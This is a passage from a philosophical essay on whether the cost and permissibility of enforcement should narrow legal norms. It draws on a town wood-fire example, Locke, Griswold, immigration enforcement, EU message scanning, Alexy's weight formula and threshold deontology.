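Suppose a town wants cleaner air in winter. It could adopt a narrow rule that bans bonfires in gardens, or a broad rule that also bans wood fires indoors. If everyone complied, the narrow rule would bring 100 units of benefit and the broad rule 130. The town could enforce either rule mildly, by answering complaints and charging small fines, or intrusively, by sending inspectors into people's homes and charging large ones. Assume that one can express the benefits and the costs in the same unit, and that the costs include the burdens on residents as well as the inspectors' wages. Then:

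value = compliance rate × benefit of full compliance − cost of enforcement

| Rule | Enforcement | Compliance rate | Benefit achieved | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Mild | 0.90 | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| Narrow | Intrusive | 0.95 | 95 | 15 | 80 |
| Broad | Mild | 0.40 | 52 | 15 | 37 |
| Broad | Intrusive | 0.90 | 117 | 50 | 67 |

The narrow rule, which covers only outdoor bonfires, works well with little effort because neighbours can see the fires. Sending in inspectors adds more cost than benefit. The broad rule also covers indoor fires, which are much harder to detect. Most people ignore it without inspections, and inspections achieve compliance only at a high cost to the town.

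A council that looked only at the benefit achieved would choose the broad rule with intrusive enforcement, which scores 117. After the costs of enforcement are subtracted, that option is worth 67, and the best option is the narrow rule with mild enforcement, at 85. The cost of enforcement therefore affects what the rule should require as well as how strictly the town should enforce it. Indoor fires are still harmful, since the town would be better off by 30 units if everyone gave them up voluntarily. Someone who believes this has a reason to stop lighting hers whatever the council decides.

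All four options are better than having no rule, which has a value of zero. If every resident agreed with the figures, the broad rule would pass Gaus's test even with inspectors in people's living rooms. It is worse only than the narrow rule, because moving from the best narrow option to the best broad one adds 27 units of benefit and 45 units of cost.

The result also depends on technology. If a sensor on a lamp post could identify the offending chimneys and cut the cost of the intrusive version of the broad rule from 50 units to below 32, the broad rule would be the better choice. People who object to a rule because of its cost should be prepared to change their minds when it falls.

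The figure of 40 per cent compliance with the broad rule under mild enforcement also assumes, less obviously, that people will obey the ban on bonfires less when it is part of a broader rule. Nine in ten residents would obey that ban if it stood alone, so at 40 per cent the town loses much of its benefit too, perhaps because complaints about indoor fires overwhelm the officers, or because people who break one half of a rule stop respecting the other half. If the town still got its 90 units from the ban on bonfires, the broad rule would need only a third of the extra 30 units to match the narrow one, since 90 + 10 − 15 is 85. Whether a town should keep a rule that many people will break therefore depends a good deal on whether disobedience spreads from one part of the rule to the rest.

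### Costs that are hard to add up

The total cost of the broad rule is 50 whether it falls evenly on all households or mostly on those that cannot afford any heating except a wood stove. But households with central heating lose a pleasant fire, while those without it lose their warmth and are also the ones inspectors will visit. Bou-Habib makes a similar point about buses: being kept off them matters far more to someone who doesn't own a car. He argues that, other things equal, people choosing a system should want to shift coercion away from those with the fewest valuable options.

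A utilitarian can partly address this by counting the loss of heating as a larger cost than the loss of a pleasant fire. Hooker goes further and gives some priority to the well-being of the worst off. Gaus in effect gives each person a veto. Any exact weight is hard to defend, but the formula's assumption that everybody has a weight of one also needs a defence.

Inspectors will sometimes fine people who burned nothing. The council could estimate how often this will happen and include the harm in the 50 units, but if Hughes is right that it is worse for a state to commit a wrong than to fail to prevent one, a wrongful fine should count for more than an equal amount of smoke damage. Broader rules may produce more of these mistakes, because the conduct they forbid is harder to define or detect. Bentham thought it unsafe to punish ingratitude because no law could define it clearly enough to spare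 the innocent.

Rights cannot be counted as costs if they are side constraints, that is, limits on what one may do however good the result. Suppose residents have a right not to have their homes searched without grounds for suspicion. The council must then exclude the options that rely on such searches rather than assign them a higher cost. In this example, the narrow rule with mild enforcement is the best option whether the right is treated as a cost or a constraint. But if the searches cost only 10 units, the broad rule with inspections would be worth 107 and would score highest, even though the right forbids it.

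Such a right has to be fairly specific. A general right not to be coerced would rule out too much because, as Bou-Habib argues, a state that protects property would also violate it. A right against searches of the home does not have this problem, since a state can protect property without searching everyone's home.

Adding up lost options may also miss part of what is wrong with coercion. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, compares a person whom a mugger forces to hand over her money with a person lost in a cold park who has to burn her money to start a fire. Both have only one decent option and both lose the money, but only the mugger's victim is under someone else's power. Lovett thinks this subordination is a large part of what makes coercion objectionable. If he is right, inspectors burden the town's residents in a way that a firewood shortage would not, even if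 the shortage put out just as many fires.

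## Arguments from objectionable means to a narrower norm

People often attack a rule by describing what officials would have to do to enforce it. Such an argument from means has a simple form:

1. Only a certain means, M, would make the norm effective.
2. M is impermissible.
3. If no permissible means would make a norm effective, lawmakers should narrow it or drop it.
4. Lawmakers should therefore narrow or drop this norm.

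Someone who argues this way treats M as forbidden, not as a drawback to be weighed, and asks what should happen to the norm if M can't be used. On the separation view, the norm need not change.

Enforcement can also be partly effective. The police would solve more murders if they could search any house at will. The law forbids this, so some murderers go free, but nobody concludes that the law should allow some murders. Anyone who argues from objectionable means therefore has to explain why lawmakers should change the norm instead of tolerating some violations.

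### Force that cannot produce belief

In seventeenth-century England the law punished Protestants who worshipped outside the established church. John Locke attacked such laws in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), partly by objecting to their means. Governments work by force, which can make a man go to church and recite the creed but cannot make him believe. Salvation, as Locke and his opponents understood it, requires sincere belief, so a man who conformed out of fear would be a hypocrite and no closer to being saved. Locke concluded that government should confine itself to what he called civil interests, such as life, liberty, health and property.

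He thought looking for the true religion was everyone's most important duty, and he did not conclude that people may believe what they like. Like Bentham's argument about drunkenness, his narrows the law but leaves the moral norm unchanged.

Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied in 1690 that force can work "indirectly and at a distance". He argued that many people hold their religion out of habit and never listen to the arguments against it. Moderate penalties could make them listen, and the arguments would then convince them. A parent who makes a child read a book does something similar.

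Locke wrote two long answers and left another unfinished. He argued that if the purpose was to make people think, the law should punish those who had not thought, including many lazy members of the Church of England. Proast's penalties would instead fall on dissenters, some of whom had thought very hard. Locke also argued that no court could tell who had considered the matter properly. Finally, since every ruler believes his own religion to be true, a principle that let an English king penalise Catholics would let a French king penalise Protestants. These are good replies, but they depend on who would suffer the force and who would use it, and no longer on the claim that force cannot affect belief.

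In "Locke: Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution" (1988), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron sides with Proast on the main point. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, but what they believe depends on what they read and hear, and a government can control that. If it burns heretical books and silences heretical preachers, it may well change what the next generation sincerely believes. Waldron also thinks that Locke's argument would be disappointing even if it worked, because it concerns the persecutor's irrationality and not the wrong he does to his victims. The argument also would not apply to a ruler who wanted only outward conformity, for the sake of public order.

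Waldron seems right about this. The objection that a means does not work no longer applies once somebody finds a way to make that means work. Anyone who would still object to religious persecution if it worked needs a different argument.

### Searching bedrooms for contraceptives

In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the United States Supreme Court struck down an 1879 Connecticut law that made it a crime to use contraceptives, even for married couples. Writing for the Court, Justice William O. Douglas asked whether the police should search "the sacred precincts of marital bedrooms" for signs of contraceptives, and called the idea repulsive. Four years earlier, in *Poe v. Ullman*, the Court had declined to rule on the same law. Douglas dissented and wrote of the state, "If it can make this law, it can enforce it," an assumption that Hughes rejects.

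In *Griswold*, the state prosecuted Estelle Griswold, who ran a branch of Planned Parenthood, and Lee Buxton, a doctor, for advising married couples on contraception at a clinic in New Haven. Each faced a $100 fine, and nobody had searched a bedroom. The state could therefore enforce the law without bedroom searches, so someone who agreed with Hughes could have urged the Court to forbid the searches and keep the ban.

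The police may search a marital bedroom for a murder weapon if they have a warrant. Searching one for contraceptives is repulsive partly because using them harms nobody, or at least not enough to justify a search. But that is an objection to what the law required. The Supreme Court soon protected access to contraceptives without relying on the objection to bedroom searches. In *Eisenstadt v. Baird* (1972), it overturned the conviction of a man who had given contraceptive foam to an unmarried woman after a public lecture, and it referred to a person's right to decide whether to have a child.

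Another of Douglas's arguments fits the form better. He pointed out that Connecticut had banned the use of contraceptives when it could have regulated their manufacture or sale, and so had chosen the approach most destructive to marriage. Inspectors can check compliance with a rule about sales by visiting shops. If a state may discourage contraception at all, it should therefore prefer the rule about sales, and here the objection to a means does support a different norm. The objection does not show that the state may discourage contraception, and in *Eisenstadt* the Court also rejected a restriction on distribution.

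### Immigration and excessive enforcement

Philosophers have developed the argument from means furthest in the debate on immigration. The norm there is that nobody may enter or stay in a country without its permission, and philosophers disagree about how freely a state may refuse permission.

Christopher Heath Wellman argues that a state that respects human rights is entitled to govern itself, which includes choosing whom to associate with and whom to refuse. In his view, just as a person may turn down any proposal of marriage, such a state may turn away any would-be immigrant. If it owes something to poor foreigners, he adds, it can send them money instead of letting them in.

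In *Enforcement Matters*, Mendoza (2015) objects that Wellman's argument omits how the state keeps people out. He describes two imaginary policies. In the first, the state can enforce its immigration rules only by detaining everyone who arrives, citizens included, for at least ninety-six hours and searching their body cavities. This treats everyone equally but violates their basic liberties. In the second, the state can enforce its rules only with a machine that vaporises anyone who crosses the border unlawfully. Citizens are safe, but the state does not treat foreigners as people whose lives matter. Wellman's own standard rules out both, since he defends only states that respect human rights.

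The examples prove that enforcement has limits. They do not prove that any actual country exceeds them, and Mendoza says himself that there is probably a middle ground. His question is what a state should do if its preferred policy needs more force than it may use. He sees four options:

- Offer people inducements to stay at home or go to another country.
- Reduce whatever attracts them.
- Keep enforcement within moral limits and accept that some people will enter without permission.
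- Keep enforcement within moral limits and change the policy so that it admits the people whom the country attracts.

Inducements may work for people who want to leave where they are and don't much care where they end up, but they work badly for a mother whose child already lives in the country or a worker whom an employer there wants to hire.

A liberal state cannot do much about those attractions either. Governments of market economies have limited control over the demand for labour. They cannot undo a history of colonial rule or seasonal migration, and they should not try to break up families. A state could remove the attraction for some parents by deporting their children, but deporting children who are citizens would violate their equal standing.

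Mendoza objects that accepting some unauthorised entry is hypocritical and creates a group of people who are easy to exploit because they risk deportation if they complain to the police about an employer or a landlord. Mendoza adds that these people keep their human rights even if they brought the trouble on themselves, and that a state which knowingly tolerates their presence shares responsibility for what happens to them.

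That leaves changing the policy. If the state admitted people with jobs or close family in the country, fewer would try to enter unlawfully, and acceptable enforcement might be enough for the rest. But the state would have to admit people it would rather exclude. Mendoza concludes that the burden of proof lies with a state that wants to keep someone out.

He may reject under-enforcement too quickly. Joseph Carens has proposed a "firewall" that would stop schools, hospitals and other services from passing information to immigration officials. This would let a state make unauthorised residents much safer without changing its admission policy. Mendoza (2020), in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, supports a similar barrier between criminal law and immigration control. A firewall would not remove the problem altogether, since employers could still threaten to report workers.

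A more generous policy also might not reduce unlawful entry as much as Mendoza expects, though American history offers some support for that expectation. According to Song's *Justice, Collective Self-Determination, and the Ethics of Immigration Control*, Mexicans once had access to about 450,000 guest-worker visas a year and received around 50,000 resident visas. In the 1960s the United States ended the guest-worker programme, and the 1965 immigration act limited each country to 20,000 visas. Similar numbers of Mexicans kept crossing to the same places, but most were now breaking the law. The change in the norm had created much of the violation that officials then tried to suppress. This suggests that a policy would need less force if it admitted closer to the number of people who actually migrate, but it does not show how many people who now stay at home would come if more could enter legally.

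### Burdens on citizens

The vaporising machine harms only people who cross unlawfully. Actual enforcement often harms people who have broken no rule, because officials cannot tell by looking who has permission to be in a country. Mendoza (2014), in *Discrimination and the Presumptive Rights of Immigrants*, discusses two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Brignoni-Ponce* (1975), the Court held that patrols could not stop a car solely because the people in it looked Mexican, but could count this as one reason among others. In *United States v. Martinez-Fuerte* (1976), it let checkpoint officers send drivers for further inspection largely because they looked Mexican. Most Latinos in the United States are there lawfully, so the burden falls mainly on people who have done nothing wrong.

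Mendoza thinks officials must treat everyone alike, as airports do when they screen every passenger, but that equal treatment is not enough. If officials stopped people at random in the street and raided any workplace they liked, they would no longer single out Latinos, but they would burden everyone's liberty too heavily. He therefore also demands protections for everyone, including a presumption that people are lawfully present, freedom from unreasonable searches, and a right to a lawyer before deportation.

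The protections must also cover unauthorised immigrants, because an official who may ignore the protections whenever he suspects someone is unauthorised can ignore them with anyone. Suppose a state forbids its police to enforce immigration law so that victims of crime will not be afraid to come forward. Officers will then deal with people who have no right to be in the country and will have to let them go. This gives Mendoza a strong argument for under-enforcement. It is less clearly an argument for changing who may enter, since a state could respect all these protections and still refuse most applications at the border.

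David Miller, who defends the state's right to exclude migrants, tries to block such arguments at an earlier step. He distinguishes coercion, which forces a person to do one particular thing, from prevention, which rules out one thing and leaves other options open. A robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint coerces its owner, but an owner who uses a gun to keep the robber from taking the wallet only prevents a theft. Miller thinks border control is mostly prevention and so needs less justification than coercion, at least until guards handcuff migrants or turn back their boats.

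Mendoza answers with an American strategy, begun in 1994, of making unlawful crossing so dangerous that people would not attempt it. According to figures he takes from the migration scholar Wayne Cornelius, at least 3,218 migrants died trying to cross the Mexican border in roughly the decade after 1995. On Miller's view, the strategy counts as prevention because the migrants could have stayed at home. But a means can be impermissible whatever one calls it. If a state may not shoot people for crossing a border, it needs a very good reason to steer them into a desert where it knows many will die.

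### Whether to reform enforcement or open the border

Alex Sager, a philosopher at Portland State University, thinks that no reform could make restrictive immigration control acceptable. *Immigration Enforcement and Domination* (Sager 2017) begins with Boubacar Bah, a tailor from Guinea who stayed in New York after his visa expired. Bah later applied for legal residence, left with permission to visit his family, and learned on his return that officials had refused his application. He chose to fight the decision from a privately run detention centre. Nine months later, staff found him unconscious with a fractured skull. They shackled him and left him in a disciplinary cell for more than thirteen hours. He died, and the immigration agency's internal review concluded that its employees were not at fault.

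One terrible case is not enough to condemn a whole system, but Sager's argument in *Bureaucracy and Domination* is more general. He draws on republican political theory, in which people are dominated if others can interfere in their lives arbitrarily. Officials who interfere with someone avoid dominating her only if she has a real opportunity to shape and contest their decisions. Every complex society has bureaucrats with some discretion, but citizens can usually vote, protest or go to court. Sager explains that migrants mostly cannot vote, and those without legal status risk deportation if they make trouble, yet the officials who deal with them can separate families or send refugees back to torture.

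Sager adds that the enforcers are hard to hold to account. Airlines, employers and universities do part of the enforcement, and private companies run prisons for profit. Some enforcement takes place abroad, as when Australia holds asylum seekers offshore or European governments rely on Libya to stop them. Sager concludes that this kind of enforcement cannot overcome domination, so restrictive policies are unacceptable in practice even if they are permissible in principle.

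Sarah Song replies that the threat of force stands behind every legal system, so the question is whether officials use it justifiably. She agrees with much of Sager's criticism and calls the detention of immigrants unjust, because it deprives people of liberty only for lacking legal status. But she concludes that states should reform enforcement by providing lawyers, training and appointing more immigration judges, drastically limiting detention, and using bonds or supported housing to ensure that people attend their hearings. She also thinks states should let long-settled migrants stay. With these changes, they could still deport recent arrivals who came without permission.

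One of Sager's two reasons for going further is that a system as humane as Song's would differ little from open borders, so states might as well open their borders. Song answers that the difference matters because a political community has a right to decide who joins it. She points out that under open borders, the government of Vietnam could do nothing if a group of rich Americans decided to move there and buy up land.

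His other reason is that the reforms will not happen, because immigration control exists largely to maintain racial hierarchies. Song acknowledges the racism but observes that it also pervades criminal justice, housing and education, which hardly anyone proposes to abolish. She is more hopeful about reform, citing the 1965 act that abolished quotas favouring northern and western Europeans.

Song is more persuasive than Sager on accountability. Sager writes that governments rely on distant and private enforcers partly to escape responsibility. If so, they chose this arrangement and could choose another. A country could close its offshore camps and private prisons and still refuse most visa applications. Sager's point about people who live abroad is stronger. Lawyers and judges can help them contest a decision but cannot give them a say in the rules. But tariffs also affect foreigners who have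 no say in them, and this alone does not seem to make tariffs illegitimate. Having no say in the rules is much worse for someone whom officials can also lock up.

Sager himself mentions a position between the two in a note to *Why Migration Justice Still Requires Open Borders*, his reply to Song. He observes that a state could regulate immigration without deporting anyone by relying on incentives, since most people want to comply with fair administrative rules. Someone could therefore reject deportation as too violent a response to overstaying a visa and still support limits on immigration. This position applies the separation view to borders, and it undermines any direct inference from the violence of deportation to open borders.

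### Scanning private messages

The European Union's dispute over private messages is a useful test because all sides accept the norm against sharing images of child sexual abuse. They disagree about whether to enforce it by having companies search everyone's messages for such images.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed requiring social networks and messaging services to detect such material, according to Mediafax's *Platformele pot scana din nou conținut cu abuzuri asupra copiilor*. The proposal, which opponents call "Chat Control", originally covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes a report that in November 2025 the member states removed from their negotiating position the explicit duty to scan all private messages, though critics expected that companies would still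 come under pressure to scan.

Companies meanwhile scanned voluntarily under a temporary exemption from privacy law, which expired in April 2026. The EU restored the exemption in July, and it now runs until 3 April 2028. According to Kosmo's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*, 314 members of the European Parliament voted to reject the measure and 276 voted against rejection, but rejection needed 360 votes. But Parliament secured an exception for encrypted messages. The exception also rules out client-side scanning, in which software on a phone checks a message before encrypting it.

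The permanent law was still unsettled at the beginning of December 2026. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, reports that the negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted messages from it as well. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and adults who approach children for sex. Parliament wants searches only for known images, only of particular users and only with a judge's approval (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). On 27 November the Irish presidency of the Council proposed making the exemption for voluntary scanning permanent and adding orders to search individual users or parts of a service, according to heise online's *Chat scanning*. The negotiators meant to finish on 8 December, but *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter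 2026) reported on 2 December that they still disagreed on important points.

The lack of permissible means to make a norm effective does not always mean that lawmakers should narrow it. Suppose Parliament is right that companies may not search everyone's messages without suspicion, and that nothing else would uncover most of the sharing of abuse images in encrypted chats. The argument from means would then imply that lawmakers should narrow the ban on these images, perhaps by permitting people to share them in encrypted chats. That conclusion is absurd, and nobody has proposed it.

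A ban on child sexual abuse images remains useful without mass scanning. Police can prosecute offenders they find through victims, informants or court-approved searches, and companies can delete images that users report. Under-enforcement leaves some children without help, but an exemption for encrypted chats would help none of them, and abusers would learn from it where they could trade images legally.

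The objection to scanning has nevertheless narrowed one norm, the proposed duty of companies to scan. Like the limit on owning chips, this duty is both a norm and a means of enforcement. It became a permission that no longer covers encrypted messages. Such changes are easier to defend than a change to the ban itself, because the duty to scan itself requires intrusion into private messages.

### When the argument succeeds

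Tolerating violations harms different people in these cases. When someone shares images of abuse and escapes detection, the violation harms the child. When a state tolerates unauthorised immigrants, much of the harm that Mendoza describes comes from the norm, because their illegal status lets an employer threaten them. Giving them legal status would remove that threat, whereas legalising abuse images would protect no child. The tax on competing firms resembles the immigration case, because exempting the honest firms would end the unfairness to them, though the public would lose the money.

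An argument from means to a narrower norm therefore succeeds if three things are true:

- (a) No better means exist. It is not enough that the present means are bad.
- (b) Under-enforcement would itself be unjust, in a way that narrowing the norm would cure.
- (c) A narrower norm would still serve the original aim.

Connecticut's law met these conditions reasonably well. Bedroom searches were unacceptable, and the state had no other way to detect whether most couples used contraceptives. In practice, drugstores sold contraceptives openly while the law kept birth-control clinics closed. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result in *Griswold*, observed that this kept birth-control advice from people who could not afford a private doctor. The state said it wanted to discourage sex outside marriage, but White could not see how banning use by married couples helped. Exempting them would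 therefore not have hindered the state's stated aim. The argument supports that exemption, which is roughly what the Court granted. The wider freedom that people gained in *Eisenstadt* needed an argument about the law's content.

For immigration, the answer depends on what the restrictions are for. If a state wants to protect its welfare system, it may be able to admit workers and close relatives and still keep numbers manageable. If the aim is to let citizens decide who joins them, as Wellman holds, a policy based largely on family ties and the labour market would defeat it. Wellman could then accept under-enforcement with a firewall as the lesser evil. To rule that out, Mendoza has to show that life behind the firewall would still be too precarious to be just. That seems likely for people who have lived in a country for many years, but much less likely for someone who arrived last month.

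## Whether more valuable norms may be enforced by harsher means

Most people would support police who closed every road out of a town to find a kidnapped child. They would object if the police did the same to recover a stolen bicycle. The roadblocks are equally intrusive in both cases, so whether a means is permissible seems to depend partly on what it protects. Yet few people think the police may torture the kidnapper's daughter to make him reveal where the child is.

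Arguments from means start from the premise that some means are impermissible. If a valuable enough aim could make any means permissible, these arguments would fail for the norms that people most want enforced.

### The proportionality test

Courts in many countries answer questions of this kind with the proportionality test. Prussian administrative courts developed an early version in the late nineteenth century to limit what the police could do. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later applied it to laws that restrict basic rights, and European courts use it too. For the town council that wants to send inspectors into homes to stop indoor wood fires, the test has four steps:

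1. Legitimate aim. The council must want something it is allowed to pursue. Cleaner air qualifies, whereas driving out poor residents does not.
2. Suitability. The inspections must do something to make the air cleaner, though they need not stop every fire.
3. Necessity. There must be no less intrusive measure that would achieve as much. If a sensor on a lamp post would find as many fires, the inspections fail.
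4. Balancing. The benefit must be large enough to justify the burden. Lawyers also call this step proportionality in the narrow sense.

The value of clean air matters mainly at the fourth step. It cannot justify inspections that find nothing or that a sensor could replace. Even when a norm is important, anyone defending a harsh means of enforcing it still has to show that the means works and that no milder one would work equally well.

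A harsh measure can pass the third step even if a milder one would achieve almost as much. If the sensor would catch only nine fires for every ten that inspectors catch, the inspections still count as necessary. At the fourth step, the council should therefore compare the inspections with the sensor, rather than with doing nothing, and decide whether catching the tenth fire is worth entering people's homes.

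### Alexy's weight formula

Philosophers distrust the balancing step. Jürgen Habermas complained that it has no rational standards, so judges weigh rights arbitrarily or out of habit. In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003) replies that judges can give reasons for grading a burden as light, moderate or serious, and can then compare the grades.

One of his easy examples is a duty to print health warnings on tobacco. The Constitutional Court regarded the duty as a light burden on producers and the dangers of smoking as serious, so the duty was plainly proportionate. A harder example concerned a satirical magazine that had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court thought that damages were a serious burden on free expression.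 The first insult belonged to a running joke about people's names and did the officer moderate harm at most, so the magazine did not have to pay for it. The second humiliated him, so the harm to him was also serious, and the Court saw no error in awarding damages for it.

Alexy turns this way of reasoning into a formula. Each side gets a score:

score = intensity × abstract weight × reliability

Intensity is how badly the right would suffer under the measure, or how badly the aim would suffer without it. Abstract weight is the importance of the right or the aim apart from the particular case. Life, for example, has more abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. Alexy scores both intensity and abstract weight as 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). Reliability is 1 if the factual claims are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently false.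 He then divides the right's score by the aim's. If the result is above 1, the measure is disproportionate. If it is exactly 1, there is a stalemate, and the legislature may decide.

Suppose a government wants to search homes without suspicion to prevent a danger that could kill a great many people but for which it has little evidence. The danger scores 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4. The searches are a severe intrusion and certain to happen, but privacy has less abstract weight than life, so they score 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. Since 8 ÷ 4 = 2, which is greater than 1, the government may not carry out the searches.

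The government could try to change this result by finding better evidence or by intruding less. If better evidence made the danger plausible, the danger would score 8, a stalemate. If it made the danger certain, the danger would score 16 and justify the searches. A moderate intrusion would score 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, a stalemate even on the weak evidence. The need for better evidence reflects Alexy's general rule that a heavier interference with a right requires more certainty about the facts. More valuable aims can therefore justify harsher means, but officials cannot make up for poor evidence just by describing a worse disaster.

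The formula also helps to find hidden assumptions. The Constitutional Court upheld Germany's criminal ban on cannabis although it considered the evidence that the ban was necessary only plausible. Alexy gives liberty and public health equal abstract weight, so public health could score at most 4 × ½ = 2. Because the restriction of liberty was certain and the Court still upheld the ban, it must have regarded a law that can send people to prison as a moderate restriction at most, which many cannabis users would dispute.

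Alexy doesn't think rights can be measured precisely, and he uses numbers only to illustrate how the judgments fit together. But *Alexy's Theory of Proportionality* objects that a judge could pick the numbers that give the result he wants. The example of the searches shows how easily this could happen. Alexy also describes a finer scale with nine grades of intensity, from 1 to 256, each double the one before. On that scale, a judge could grade the danger as "very serious" (256) and the searches as the lowest kind of serious intrusion (64). With everything else unchanged, the danger scores 256 and the searches 128, so the government may now search, even though the facts about the danger and the searches are the same.

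The choice of scale matters most for extreme dangers. With three grades, an explosion that would kill a thousand people and an epidemic that would kill a billion both get a 4. Likewise, a claim with one chance in ten of being true and a claim with one chance in a million could both be "not evidently false" and get a ¼. The formula's grades are usually fine enough for judges reviewing ordinary statutes, but they are too coarse to determine whether a danger to all of humanity would justify extraordinary means.

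### Raising the stakes

The invented town shows what happens without such limits on the scale. If scientists discovered that wood smoke is ten times as harmful as the council thought, the benefits of both rules would rise tenfold, but the costs of enforcement would stay the same.

| Rule | Enforcement | Original value | Value with tenfold benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Mild | 85 | 895 |
| Narrow | Intrusive | 80 | 935 |
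| Broad | Mild | 37 | 505 |
| Broad | Intrusive | 67 | 1,120 |

With benefits ten times as large, the broad rule with inspectors beats the narrow rule by 1,120 to 935, though it lost at the original values. It becomes the best option once the benefits exceed about 1.7 times the original ones. Anyone who decides only by adding up benefits and costs must accept that the means of enforcing a norm may become harsher without limit as the norm becomes more valuable.

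If the residents' right against searches without suspicion is a side constraint, both intrusive options are ruled out and the narrow rule is again the best, by 895 to 505. The town then loses 225 units of value by respecting the right, the difference between 1,120 and 895. At the original figures it lost nothing. Christopher Kutz, a law professor who writes about torture, observes that a right is really tested when respecting it directly reduces welfare. If the benefits were a hundred times the original ones, the town would lose 2,655 units. People who believe in side constraints have to explain why a town should accept a loss that grows with the benefits it gives up.

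### Means that no aim can justify

Robert Nozick gave the best-known explanation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a mob that would kill people and burn part of a town unless it saw someone punished for a crime. If the police framed an innocent man, they would violate his rights but prevent many worse violations. Someone trying to minimise rights violations would therefore frame him. Nozick thought this misunderstood rights, which limit what the police may do to the man and do not require the police to maximise respect for rights overall.

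Nozick's reason was that people live separate lives. A person may put up with pain at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, because she is the one who benefits. He denied that society is a larger person who can make the same trade-off. If the police sacrifice the innocent man, other people benefit and he gets nothing in return.

The United Nations Convention against Torture (1984) says that not even war or a public emergency can justify torture. In Frankfurt in 2002, police arrested a law student who had kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy and collected the ransom. They thought the boy might still be alive, so the deputy police chief had an officer threaten the kidnapper with severe pain. The kidnapper told them where to look, but he had already killed the boy. A German court convicted both officers but gave them only a warning and suspended fines. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European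 Court of Human Rights held that the threat was inhuman treatment and that the ban on such treatment applies even when someone's life is at risk.

Nobody concluded that the law against kidnapping should demand less, so this constraint on means did not change the norm. It is harder to say how many other means deserve the same absolute ban. One argument in *Rule Utilitarian and Deontologist Perspectives on Comparisons of Torture and Killing* (Buha, 2010) is that torture attacks someone who is defenceless and is aimed at human dignity. That is hardly true of searching a garage for chips, and most legal systems let the police search a home with a judge's approval.

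Some people support an absolute ban on torture for practical reasons. According to the law-review essay *Heaven*, the American judge Richard Posner thought torture was necessary on rare occasions but still wanted to ban it outright. Under his approach, officials would make exceptions without admitting it, because he thought any regular procedure for approving torture would lead to overuse. *Heaven* points out that under President George W. Bush the highest levels of government approved certain techniques for very limited cases, and the abuse spread anyway. This is a good reason for a firm rule, and it could also apply to surveillance. But because the argument is about consequences, it depends on evidence that limited permissions do spread.

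### Constraints that give way

Nozick left open whether his constraints would hold if the alternative was "catastrophic moral horror". Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, thinks they would not. In 1989 he denied that one should let a nuclear war happen rather than torture one innocent person. On his view, known as threshold deontology, one may not torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but the consequences override this constraint if enough lives are at risk.

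Suppose the threshold in the town is 1,000 units, so the right against inspections gives way once the town would lose more than that by respecting it. If the benefits are ten times the original ones, the town would lose 225 units, so the council must respect the right. If they are a hundred times the original ones, it would lose 2,655, and the inspectors may go in. The right gives way once the benefits are about 39 times the original ones.

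Larry Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, objects that nobody can explain where the threshold lies. If a thousand lives can justify torture, it is unclear why nine hundred cannot. He also shows that a threshold has strange effects on cases near it. If the threshold is a thousand lives and 999 people are in danger, the police may not torture anyone to save them. If one more person wanders into danger, the police may use torture to save them all. So it seems an officer could make torture permissible by pushing a bystander into danger.

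The difficulty of naming an exact number does not refute threshold deontology. Heaps exist even though nobody can say how many grains of sand make one, and a legislature that needs an exact line can choose it, as it does with speed limits. According to Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Alexander's deeper complaint is that thresholds are alien to deontology and that its defenders add them only to escape devastating counterexamples.

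One answer is to let the threshold depend on how serious the wrong is, so that torture takes far more to justify than a search. Alexy's balancing leads to something similar without any fixed line. He thinks that strengthening the reasons for an extraordinarily serious violation can hardly ever justify it. Such thresholds seem less arbitrary, but they also bring the view closer to ordinary weighing with a very large weight on rights. This may not matter much for enforcement, since on either view intrusive means need a much better justification than a small net gain.

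Officials are a more realistic version of the bystander in Alexander's example. They usually decide for themselves whether an emergency is grave enough to suspend a right, so they can reach the threshold by exaggerating the danger. A threshold is therefore much safer if someone who does not want the power to suspend the right, such as a court, decides whether the danger has reached it.

### People responsible for a danger and bystanders

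The figures for the town do not distinguish between a household that secretly burns wood and one that has never lit a fire. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, thinks that such differences are crucial. In *Killing in War* (2009), he calls people liable to a harm if they have acted in such a way that the harm would not wrong them, usually because they are responsible for a wrongful threat to someone else. He then distinguishes two limits:

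- Narrow proportionality limits the harm one may do to people who are liable. A man who is about to slap somebody is liable to a push, but not to a bullet.
- Wide proportionality limits the harm one may do to people who are not liable. They have kept all their rights, so one may harm them only to prevent a much greater harm to others.

Suppose a developer secretly starts a training run that the law forbids. If inspectors cut the power to its data centre, the burden falls on those who created the danger, and the worse the danger, the more the inspectors may do to them. A film studio that has to register its graphics chips, or a family whose garage the police search, has created no danger. Harsh means are therefore much easier to defend if officials can aim them at violators.

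A developer might honestly believe that its model was safe. McMahan discusses a similar case, in which a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car and is about to hit a pedestrian. He thinks she is liable to defensive force, because she chose to drive and knew that driving carries a small risk. Others find this too harsh, since careful people take the same risk every day. On McMahan's view, an honest developer could be liable to a forced shutdown. That would not by itself justify imprisoning its engineers, because punishment normally requires blame.

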